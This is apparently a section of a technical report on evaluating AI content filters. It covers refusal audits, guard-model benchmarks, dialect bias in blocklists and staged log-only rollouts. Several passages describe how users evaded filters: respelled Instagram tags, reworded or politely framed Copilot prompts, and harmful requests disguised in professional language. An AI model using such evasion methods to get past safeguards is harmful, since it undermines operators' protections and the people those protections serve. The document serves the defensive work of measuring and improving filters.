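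The form of a refusal can also suggest where it happens. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model generates itself. Error messages and canned replies suggest a filter around the model. Models from different developers can also differ greatly in what they refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts about subjects that DeepSeek's R1 model censors, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13.

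A test that counts only refusals also misses replies that omit information without refusing, and could score them as normal answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model with its final answers. For 12 topics, or 1.9%, none of the prompt's keywords appeared even in the reasoning. In other cases, they appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

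Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of political false positives in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, in sets that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models in the study (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) were substantially more likely to refuse requests set in China than those set in foreign or fictional places. Requests to organise people drew more refusals than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government.

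A word list could produce that effect, since only a few words changed, but so could the models' training. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platform as refusals, so their main results combine those blocks with the models' own refusals. Their comparison with American models is weaker, because although the gap in refusals was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, this difference was not statistically significant and vanished when they left out two of the more permissive American models. In preliminary tests with reworded requests, the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

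## How people reworded banned terms on Instagram and Microsoft's image generator

Test questions cannot show how many people will reword their requests once a service starts refusing them. Such rewording has a longer record on social media than on AI services, and Instagram's attempt to hide posts that encourage eating disorders is one of the better-measured cases.

### Restricted tags on Instagram

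Press reports in early 2012 drew attention to "thinspiration" blogs, which present extreme thinness as an ideal. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced plans to limit such material. Instagram stopped returning results for some tags and put a content advisory in front of others.

In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor and colleagues searched the tags on 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for altered spellings of 17 tags that Instagram had restricted, and found hundreds. The spellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used them had 15–30% higher participation and support for eating disorders. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

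The full headline of that press release also includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse", which the study cannot establish. Chancellor and colleagues had no similar, unrestricted community to compare, and Instagram grew enormously over those years. The people who learned a new spelling were probably already the most committed. That alone could explain both the higher engagement and the darker posts, even if the restrictions had changed nobody's behaviour.

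The study also starts from existing posts, so it leaves out people who met a restricted tag and gave up. How many did so is the most important missing number for someone testing a filter. Rewording clearly happened on a large scale, but the share of affected users who did it can't be calculated from these data.

People might reword banned terms sooner on an AI service than they did on Instagram, because a prompt has to work only once, for the person who typed it. An Instagram tag is useful only if other people search for the same one, so a group has to settle on each new spelling and spread it.

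*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes later users who went beyond respelling and stopped using tags or other textual cues to connect their posts with eating disorders. Testing a blocklist against every known misspelling would have revealed nothing about these posts, because they contained no word to match.

The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to support organisations first. People who can still find what they searched for have less reason to invent a new spelling. Sending a flagged AI request to a weaker model might reduce rewording for the same reason, if the weaker model's answer satisfies the user.

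### Microsoft's blocked prompts

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, looked for faults in the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He reported his findings internally in December 2023 and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, but it did not. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

Jones's main complaint was that innocent requests could produce offensive images. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that he found the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an image that included a sexualised woman. Phrases from the abortion debate had produced demons and violent scenes. Copilot Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and Jones said that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems.

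Within two days Microsoft had blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Stuff (2024) tried the phrases and found them blocked too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* adds that at least one misspelling was blocked, so either the filter also caught small spelling errors or Microsoft had listed that misspelling. The tool also refused to draw children with assault rifles, and it now warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

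The broadcaster CNBC could still produce images of bloody car crashes and Disney characters, and a synonym for "car accident" still brought up women in revealing clothes. In Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, the reporter typed the same synonym on its own and got a refusal, then put it into a polite question and got several pictures, none of them sexualised. He seems to have tried each version only once. Greene and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 often accepted a prompt one week and refused it the next, so chance may explain the different result as much as the wording does.

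This case is odd because the blocked phrases were harmless. A user who wanted a picture of a "pro life person" had not asked for demons. Microsoft was using a prompt filter to hide a fault in what the model drew, so the filter refused people with ordinary requests, while others could still get the violent picture by using a different phrase, even if they weren't trying to evade the filter. Microsoft conceded in the refusal notice that "sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake". Checking the finished image would have addressed the fault more directly, as OpenAI had already found with pictures of public figures.

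Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters, but it gave no error rates. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes a similar round of changes in January, after sexual images of Swift spread on Twitter and reporters traced them to people using Designer. In another case, Microsoft's Bing image generator rejected the word "Disney", but 404 Media could still produce Disney's logo by describing the company without naming it. The reporter found that the set of permitted prompts changed several times while he was writing the article, so results from a test that morning would have been out of date.

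Sexual requests were still reaching Copilot in September 2026. Windows Central's *From AI breast enlargement to She-Hulk porn* relays a report that contractors who review Copilot prompts see many such requests. Microsoft had asked these contractors to rate how well Copilot fulfilled each request, and flagging inappropriate ones was not part of the job. Their reviews are therefore of little use for estimating how many sexual requests the filters stop.

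### A word filter that drew attention to the word

In March 2026, a much cruder filter failed on Microsoft's Discord chat server for Copilot users. Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of “Microslop,” bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reported that the server was blocking any message containing "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company. After the news came out, people arrived to test the filter and quickly found respellings that passed. Microsoft then hid the message history and stopped many members from posting.

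In *Microsoft blocks the word 'Microslop' in Copilot Discord*, Jacobs reports that a Microsoft spokesperson called the filter a temporary measure against spammers who were already disrupting the server. Both accounts may be true, and neither includes message counts, so it's unclear how much of the flood the filter caused. But some of it clearly came from people who typed the word there only because Microsoft had banned it. The restrictions on Instagram seem to have changed how people spelled things, while the Discord filter also changed who posted and presumably raised the base rate of the messages it was meant to stop.

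### The traffic that a filter creates

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a notation for this. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the data that the model then meets. Let $\theta$ stand for a filter, with all its entries and thresholds, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the traffic that arrives when that filter is in force. A loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the filter handles a request $Z$. The expected loss of one filter, $\theta'$, on the traffic that another filter, $\theta$, brings about is

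$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta')$$

which Perdomo and colleagues call the decoupled performative risk. Write $\theta_0$ for the service before the new filter and $\theta_1$ for the service with it. A held-out test estimates $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_0,\theta_1)$, the new filter's loss on the old traffic. After enforcement, the operator lives with $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_1,\theta_1)$. A larger held-out sample gives a more precise estimate of the first quantity and does nothing to close the gap between them. Audit mode has the same limit.

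The invented service from the first section shows how large the gap can be. It receives 100 harmful requests a day, each from a different person for simplicity, and the filter flags 90 of them in testing. Suppose a third of those 90 people respond to enforcement by giving up or finding wording that passes.

| What the 30 people do | Harmful requests | Flagged | Let through | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
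| Nothing (the held-out test) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Give up | 70 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Reword from the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Try the old wording, then reword | 130 | 90 | 40 | 69% |

If the 30 reword their requests from the start, recall falls from 90% to 60% and the number of misses quadruples, even though the filter hasn't changed. If we count each miss as a loss of 1, the expected loss per harmful request rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

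The operator may not notice a serious failure, because it can look the same as successful deterrence in the log of blocked requests. The flags include 60 harmful requests whether people give up or reword from the start. In the last row, the log doesn't change at all. Even the drop from 90 to 60 would be hard to see in the total, because the filter also flags about 5,000 harmless requests a day, and random variation alone would move that number by around 70.

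A recall of 60% isn't enough to work out how many people reworded their requests, either. If the filter still caught half of the reworded requests, 60 of the 90 people would have had to reword theirs to produce the same recall.

### Whether updating the list catches up

The usual response is to update the filter on the new traffic, then update it again when the traffic changes. Perdomo and colleagues call a filter performatively stable if it is the best available choice for the traffic it induces, so that updating it again would return the same filter. They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a filter if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and if small changes to the filter cause only small changes in the traffic. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

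A word list fits the condition on small changes poorly, because adding one entry barely alters the list but can push everyone who was using that word to another one overnight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops the condition and allows traffic to change abruptly, as long as the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped as a function of the model's settings). Entries in a word list are either present or absent, so the list has no continuous settings, and the result applies more naturally to trained classifiers.

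A blocklist can be stable and still catch almost nobody. Suppose everyone who means harm has switched to everyday phrases that the operator can't block without also refusing thousands of harmless users. The list would then be stable, because no update would improve it.

The framework also assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ stays fixed, so the same filter would induce the same traffic whenever the operator deployed it. That is doubtful, because the altered spellings on Instagram became more complex over the years. People learn from earlier blocks and from each other, so an operator who restored last year's list would see different traffic from last year's.

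### What it costs to reword

Whether someone rewords a banned term depends on how much trouble it is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this decision, with spam email as the main example. An adversary knows how the classifier works and incurs a penalty for each feature of a message that he changes, such as a word. He looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that will get the message through, and makes them only if success is worth more to him than the penalty. The classifier's designer can work out the same changes in advance and treat a message as suspicious if it looks like spam altered in this way. In the paper's experiments, this approach did much better against such an adversary than an ordinary spam filter. The model assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other, which real operators and attackers don't.

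An exact word list is about as easy to evade as a filter can be. A user has to change only the words that match, and often one letter in each is enough. The reworded request usually works almost as well, because modern AI models can interpret most misspellings and roundabout descriptions. A classifier that evaluates the whole request can force the user to make more changes, some of which may keep the user from getting what they wanted.

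If the model is right, the length of a list is a bad measure of its strength. Adding a term makes rewording harder only if it blocks the easiest alternative still available. A library of 10,000 keywords, the minimum in China's standard, could leave one obvious synonym for each keyword unblocked and be no harder to get around than a library of 1,000. To measure that difficulty, testers have to try rewording banned terms and record how much effort it takes, as in the laboratory tests of adaptive attacks.

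Penalties are the other way to deter rewording. Microsoft's warning about suspension made each failed attempt riskier, at least for people who cared about their accounts. But people blocked by mistake face the same penalties, and rewording increases the share of penalties that are mistaken. In the invented service, precision falls from 1.8% to 1.2% when a third of the blocked users reword from the start. The people who have learned to reword receive no warnings.

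## Filters applied to users they were not built for

Instagram's users changed their spelling in response to a filter. Error rates can change just as much when nobody reacts to the filter but the operator applies it to a new group of people who write differently. The filter may then miss more harmful requests, flag more harmless ones, or do both.

### A search-engine word list applied to the web

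C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of English web pages for training language models. Its creators deleted every page that contained even one word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word only makes the user type a few more letters.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%) but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged more than three times the length of those that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and so is a long document that a user pastes into a chatbot.

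Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identities they searched for, sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal. They also estimated each page's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in a remaining category.

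This barely shows in the overall removal rate. Pages in African American English made up only about 0.1% of the corpus before the word list was applied, so keeping every one of them would have lowered the overall rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

The dialect figures are rough because they come from a model that other researchers had trained on tweets, so it was also applied to a population it was not built for. At least one reclaimed slur on the list is probably also a cue that this model uses to recognise African American English, so the dialect labels and the removals are not independent. The list filtered training data rather than user requests, so the harm was less direct: models trained on C4 learn from less text by the affected groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the share of African American Language in major training datasets as low as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents.

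Filters that judge individual messages make similar mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies opposing hate speech, and texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that didn't name a group, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

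### Social-media filters on chatbot prompts

When public chatbots spread in early 2023, the available moderation models had mostly been trained on social media posts. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several of them on prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. The 10,166 prompts in the dataset come from two weeks in March and April 2023, and 7.1% of them are toxic. After a scoring service called Perspective was used to set aside the prompts least likely to be toxic, four researchers labelled the rest.

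| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

The first three filters failed by missing toxic prompts. They seldom flagged harmless ones, so an operator who judged them only by complaints from wrongly blocked users would have thought they worked well. HateBERT instead flagged too many harmless prompts, nearly nine in ten if its figures hold for the whole dataset. Its precision was slightly below the share of toxic prompts in the dataset, so flagging prompts at random would have worked about as well.

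Lin and colleagues attribute the filters' poor performance to a difference in how people write. Social media users mostly post opinions, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and a toxic instruction can look friendly. To test the effect of the training data, they trained the same small language model on different datasets. Trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, the model reached 37.2% recall and 50.2% precision on ToxicChat. Trained on half of ToxicChat, it reached 68.7% recall and 75.9% precision on the other half.

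Some of that improvement may come from near-copies of the same prompt appearing in both the training and test data, because Lin and colleagues split the data at random. Recall rose from 5.1% to 83.5% on jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues found are the prompts people most often share and reuse. The data are also over 99% English and come from people trying a free research demonstration. A company's own users may be quite different, a problem Anthropic also faces when it compares public chat data with its own traffic.

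### Guard models on unseen datasets

Guard models are classifiers that developers release as ready-made filters for AI services. Most are trained on prompts rather than social media posts, which removes the mismatch in ToxicChat, but they can still be applied to users they were not built for.

In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the datasets that contain only harmless prompts or only attacks show false positives and missed attacks separately. His classifier flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the Enron archive when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. On a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the training data excluded that collection. The samples in each comparison differ somewhat, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

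Fomin also tested two existing prompt-injection detectors. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the plainly harmful requests, which it was not designed to detect. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so an operator who looked only at recall would choose it despite its high false-positive rate.

Public test prompts can also leak into a guard model's training data, so some researchers write new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

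These two drops in accuracy have different causes. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a filter that passes nearly everything will lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. By a rough calculation from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% on the public prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones. LlamaGuard's recall was poor on both sets, at about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones, so most or all of its 26-point drop in accuracy came from the change in the mix of prompts.

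Even for Qwen3Guard, the result doesn't prove that public prompts had leaked into training, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Young wrote them to be difficult, setting harmful requests in plausible professional situations. They are therefore a better test of how a filter handles a careful attacker than of how it handles an ordinary new customer.

### Rules and languages

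*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both style and local rules. Language models extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and wrote test prompts in each of 13 language settings, without translation. For each rule, they wrote plain prompts, then harder ones that put the same violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The harmless prompts also mention forbidden subjects, so a filter cannot pass the test by matching words.

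| Guard model | Recall, plain | Recall, harder | False-positive rate, plain | False-positive rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 46% | 47% | 46% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |

On the harder prompts, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate fell to zero because it flagged almost nothing. Llama-Guard-3-1B had the most stable recall of the four filters, but it flagged harmless and harmful prompts about equally often, so it distinguished them about as well as chance.

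The misses are partly due to differing definitions of harm. Some of the rules cover the obligations of AI developers, which a general-purpose guard model would not be expected to treat as harmful content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was given the relevant rule with each prompt, which may explain much of its lead. The labels are also imperfect. Five language models assigned them, and human checkers agreed with 81.6% of a sample. An operator entering a new country is likely to face the same difficulty, because a filter can work as designed and still not meet local rules.

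The table gives little evidence about the effect of language itself, because the prompts became harder within the same languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) examined that effect directly in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword lexicon to two current multilingual guard models, on harmful messages and harmless look-alikes in 11 languages. In English, for example, one message uses a slur as an attack and another uses the same slur in solidarity. For each language, they compared an individual native speaker's accuracy with how reliably each system scored harmful messages above harmless ones.

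The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

Sabadin and colleagues also found that a language the system handles very badly can appear to get the fairest treatment if the tester reports only false positives. For example, a word list with no Tamil entries flags hardly any harmless Tamil messages, but it also flags hardly any harmful ones. They suggest comparing the two errors across languages. If the languages with the fewest false positives consistently have the most misses, the differences come from the filter's coverage or threshold rather than from what people are saying. But one of their five systems had both its highest false-positive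 rate and its highest miss rate in the same language. Changing its threshold would reduce one of those errors only by increasing the other.

### Testing a filter on a new group

An operator can start by reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately for each language, profession and product. Products are the easiest to separate, because the operator usually knows which application sent a request. Error rates can also differ greatly between products. Fomin used a general language model as a filter, with several versions of its instructions. One version flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall but 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset, which would make an email assistant useless.

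Users are harder to group by profession, because few services ask what they do. Guessing a user's profession from their text has the same problem as the C4 dialect labels, since the words that identify a toxicologist may also be on the blocklist. Asking volunteers to state their profession avoids this problem, and could work for groups such as the biologists and security researchers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Existing tests cover some fields. For example, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false-positive rates for separate categories of risk within law.

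The next step is to have people who know the group check the labels. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect. Under the original labels, a filter that correctly passed such tweets would have appeared to miss harmful content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the same kind of error in an English benchmark, which labels too much harmless content as harmful and so inflates the apparent miss rate of the paper's guard model. That conclusion favours the paper's own model, but anyone can check it by relabelling a sample.

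*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a test for local users with only a few experts. Its test for Singapore covers Singlish (a local creole based on English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples in six categories of harm. The researchers then chose the three language models that agreed best with the six people and used a majority vote of those models to label all 1,341 Singlish examples. Agreement between each model and the human consensus averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifty examples is a small sample for six categories, but it is much better than having no human labels.

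The harmful examples must also stay harmful in translation, because a filter that passes an insult that is no longer insulting has not made a mistake. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either toned down toxic text or mistranslated local slang, so language professionals prepared sample translations to guide the translating model. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers 10 African languages, reports how well its annotators agreed in each one. The measured error rates are less reliable for languages where agreement is low.

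The mix of examples also affects scores here. In the Singapore test, 76.6% of examples are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would reach an F1 score of 87%. Language models generated more than a fifth of the Singlish examples specifically to fool existing filters. Low scores on the test therefore don't show how a filter would treat ordinary Singlish speakers, and high scores may not show much either unless missed unsafe examples and wrongly flagged safe ones are reported separately.

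An operator with trustworthy labels can reset the threshold, and ToxicChat shows how much this can help and where it stops helping. Perspective caught 2.7% of toxic prompts at its recommended threshold of 0.7. Lin and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.04 to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless. In their trial, only 1 of 48 toxic prompts scored below that threshold, but 39% of all prompts scored above it. Perspective's scores contained useful information about chatbot prompts, but no threshold would have made it a good filter for them.

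One way to find out in advance how a filter will perform on new users is to choose a threshold that gives a low false-positive rate on known data, then apply it unchanged to datasets the classifier has never seen. *Confidently Wrong* describes a recent evaluation of this kind. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which covers general text classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people, recommends setting thresholds separately for each language and never on pooled data. It advises collecting more training data when the rate of uncertain cases is high. It also notes that separate thresholds require the software to identify the language first, which it does less reliably for languages with little data.

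### Fifty conversations from a small group

Suppose an operator tests a filter on a random sample of 5,000 harmless conversations. A group that makes up 1% of users supplies about 50 of them. If the filter flags none of the 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or about 6%, on the group's false-positive rate. The group's true rate could therefore be 5% even if the rate for the whole sample is 0.5%.

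To show that the group's false positive rate is below 0.5%, staff would need about 600 of its conversations with no false positives. They would have to collect 60,000 conversations to get that many by random sampling. It is much less work to sample the group directly and then weight its results at 1% in the overall figure. The conversations should also come from many different people, or even the 6% bound will be too optimistic.

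Recall is even harder to measure, because even 600 random conversations would probably include no harmful ones. Testers have to collect or write harmful examples for each group, with help from people who know how its members would phrase them.

Small samples can also make a filter's error rates appear to differ between groups when the true rates are the same. If a filter has a true false-positive rate of 5% in each of 11 languages and is tested on 50 harmless prompts per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average, by chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues show that chance inflates the measured gap even when a system serves every language equally, and that the usual method of estimating the gap's margin of error (resampling the same data many times) is unreliable. Before treating a gap as unfairness, an operator can simulate how large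 it would be if all the groups had the same true rate.

### Looser thresholds and imitation

If tests show that a filter flags too many of toxicologists' harmless requests, raising the threshold for toxicologists is an easy fix, but it also lets more harmful requests through. In an invented example, a filter flags 0.5% of most people's harmless requests and catches 90% of harmful ones, and the scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve with the same spread. Toxicologists' harmless requests score one standard deviation higher on average than other people's, so the filter flags nearly 6% of them. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation brings that back to 0.5%, but the filter then catches only 61% of harmful requests.

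That may be acceptable if toxicologists almost never send harmful requests, but attackers can pretend to be toxicologists. If the filter chooses the threshold from the wording of a request, an attacker only has to write like a toxicologist. If all 100 of the day's harmful requests are written this way, 39 will pass instead of 10.

Professional language often gets harmful requests past filters even without a special threshold. In Young's test, the guard models let through 87% of the prompts that presented a harmful request as corporate business and 74% of those that presented one as research. These were difficult prompts, and some closely resembled what a genuine employee or researcher might ask, which makes them hard to tell apart from genuine requests using only the text.

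Verified access is a partial solution. The operator checks a person's identity, employer and purpose, then applies the looser threshold to that person's account, and only for the subject they work on. An attacker can no longer get the looser threshold just by sounding like a toxicologist. They have to deceive the people who do the checking, steal a verified account or recruit someone who has one, and the operator can close the account afterwards. Students, independent researchers and employees of institutions that the operator cannot easily check still face the stricter threshold and its false positives, even if they are honest.

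Restricting a looser threshold to verified users doesn't work for dialects and languages. Nobody should have to prove that they speak African American English before a chatbot will answer them, and anyone with translation software can send a request in Tamil, so any attacker can use a looser threshold for a language. To reduce false positives there without letting more harmful requests through, the operator needs a classifier that is more accurate in that language, which usually means collecting examples from the people who speak it.

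## Running a filter in log-only mode before it blocks

An operator can run a filter in log-only mode on traffic from people it wasn't built for and collect their real requests. Website operators were doing this with web application firewalls, which check each request to a site for signs of an attack, long before AI services did.

### Detection-only mode in web firewalls

ModSecurity, a widely used firewall of this kind, does little until the operator adds a set of rules, such as the free OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS). According to netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, the rules often look for keywords or typical patterns, so they resemble blocklist entries more than trained classifiers.

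The recommended configuration for ModSecurity starts in "DetectionOnly" mode to reduce the chance of disruption after installation. The firewall checks every request and logs the matches, but lets everything through while the operator looks for false alarms. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blog that lets its writers format posts with HTML. An ordinary HTML heading matches a rule against malicious scripts because the rule doesn't account for the blog software's own safeguards. The log entry includes the rule's number, the form field and the matching text, which is usually enough to find the cause.

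Deleting the rule would stop the false alarms but leave the whole site without its protection. OWASP CRS shows how to exempt only the blog post field from the rule, either everywhere or on one page. It advises against editing the rule because the next update would undo the change.

According to netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, the rule set can produce thousands of false alarms at its stricter settings. Each rule that a request matches adds to the request's score, and the firewall blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. netnea recommends clearing the false alarms before lowering the threshold to a level where the firewall stops real attacks. A very high threshold works much like detection-only mode, because hardly any request reaches it.

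Cassar, writing for the web security company Peakhour, reports that teams with a noisy log often leave the firewall in log-only mode forever or disable each rule that causes a complaint.

### The same choice in AI services

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare let customers run AI filters without blocking. In this mode, the user gets the model's usual answer unless the customer's own software acts on the filter's flag. The services differ in what they record and whether a customer can test its own word list this way.

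Microsoft calls this setting "annotate only" on Azure. It returns the category of harm, a severity level and whether the filter blocked the content, alongside the model's answer. Microsoft does not store prompts for content filtering, so customers have to save the prompts and annotations themselves. Custom blocklists can return annotations, but Microsoft's guide doesn't explain how to run one without blocking. According to Microsoft, the setting is unavailable for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), where filters must block whatever they detect.

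Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch its OpenAI models to annotate only. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes how his company ran into problems because it couldn't turn off blocking. Its transcription product worked well for doctors, but when the company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, the self-harm filter kept blocking their clinical notes. The company had already asked Microsoft for an exemption. A log-only trial with a few psychologists would have revealed the problem quickly, since they routinely assess the risk of self-harm.

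Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has a "detect" mode that returns its findings in a report called a trace. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses a violence filter as its example. At high strength, the filter blocks content even when it detects violence with only low confidence. In detect mode, the trace shows the low-confidence detection and that the filter took no action. The customer can then lower the strength and try again.

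Bedrock has the clearest support for word lists. AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig* lets customers set each custom word or phrase to block or detect, with separate settings for prompts and answers. A customer could therefore test one entry while enforcing the rest. The trace records which term matched, according to AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*.

Google's Model Armor has two modes, "inspect only" and "inspect and block", according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Logging is a separate setting, so a customer who chooses "inspect only" without turning on logging may have no records to review after the trial. With logging on, the record includes the prompt, the answer and the filters' results, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. The settings page has no plain word list, and customers who want their own detection rules use templates from Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection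 service.

Cloudflare checks prompts on their way to whichever model a customer uses. According to Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode*, log mode stores the full request in encrypted form but has only three fixed rules. Production mode lets customers write their own rules to log or block requests, but it records only metadata. Neither mode records the model's answer, so customers can't tell from the log whether the model refused a flagged request on its own.

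Cloudflare's customers can define topics to detect, such as "competitors", and Cloudflare scores each prompt's relevance to the topic. Radwan and Deschamps report in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that the company chose a language model rather than a keyword list to detect unsafe topics.

### A staged rollout

AWS advises customers to start blocking once they get the results they are looking for. Customers have to decide what those results should be, preferably before the trial begins, because an operator who sees the log first may be tempted to accept whatever error rate it shows.

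Suppose an operator wants to introduce a list of 20 patterns, one of which is "kill a". It finalizes the list and decides that, to pass, the list may wrongly flag at most 0.15% of harmless requests overall and at most 1% in any one product. It also sets an end date so that the trial doesn't become the permanent log-only mode that Cassar describes. A two-week trial would cover every day of the week twice. Anthropic ran one shadow deployment of its classifiers for a month.

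The invented service from earlier receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The list flags 5,090 requests a day, including 90 of the harmful ones, which is a generous assumption for a word list. The operator doesn't know how many of the flagged requests are harmful, so staff label a random sample of 500 and find nine that are.

That sample is enough for a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If 491 of 500 hits are harmless, the list wrongly flags about 5,000 requests a day, or 0.5% of traffic, and sampling error barely changes the figure. The other nine hits put the number of harmful requests caught at about 92 a day, but that estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 170.

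The staff then break down the errors by pattern. About 400 of the 500 hits came from "kill a", and only one of those was harmful. The other 19 patterns produced about five hits each, too few to judge any of them, so the staff draw up to 100 more hits per pattern from the two-week log. When they combine the results, they weight each pattern by its number of hits so that a pattern that rarely matches doesn't count as much as "kill a".

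Most of the "kill a" hits are about stopping software, and others are about killing a few hours at an airport. The staff narrow the pattern instead of deleting it, exempting the phrase when the next words are "process", "few hours" or something similar, much like exempting one form field from a firewall rule. Exempting every message that contains the word "process" would be too broad, because a violent request could contain it too.

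The staff can test the narrower pattern on the stored hits, because it can only match requests that the old pattern also matched. They couldn't test a broader pattern this way, because its new matches would be among the requests that the log of hits leaves out. The daily totals, which the staff can only estimate, are as follows:

| | Flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | False-positive rate |
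|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 5,090 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 0.50% |
| "Kill a" narrowed | 1,280 | 89 | 1,191 | 7.0% | 0.12% |
| "Kill a" deleted | 990 | 80 | 910 | 8.1% | 0.09% |

The narrowed list meets the overall pass mark. Deleting the pattern would make the list slightly more precise, but it would catch nine fewer harmful requests a day. Keeping the narrowed pattern adds 281 wrong flags a day, or about 31 for each of those nine requests. An operator might accept that ratio for threats of violence but not for swearing.

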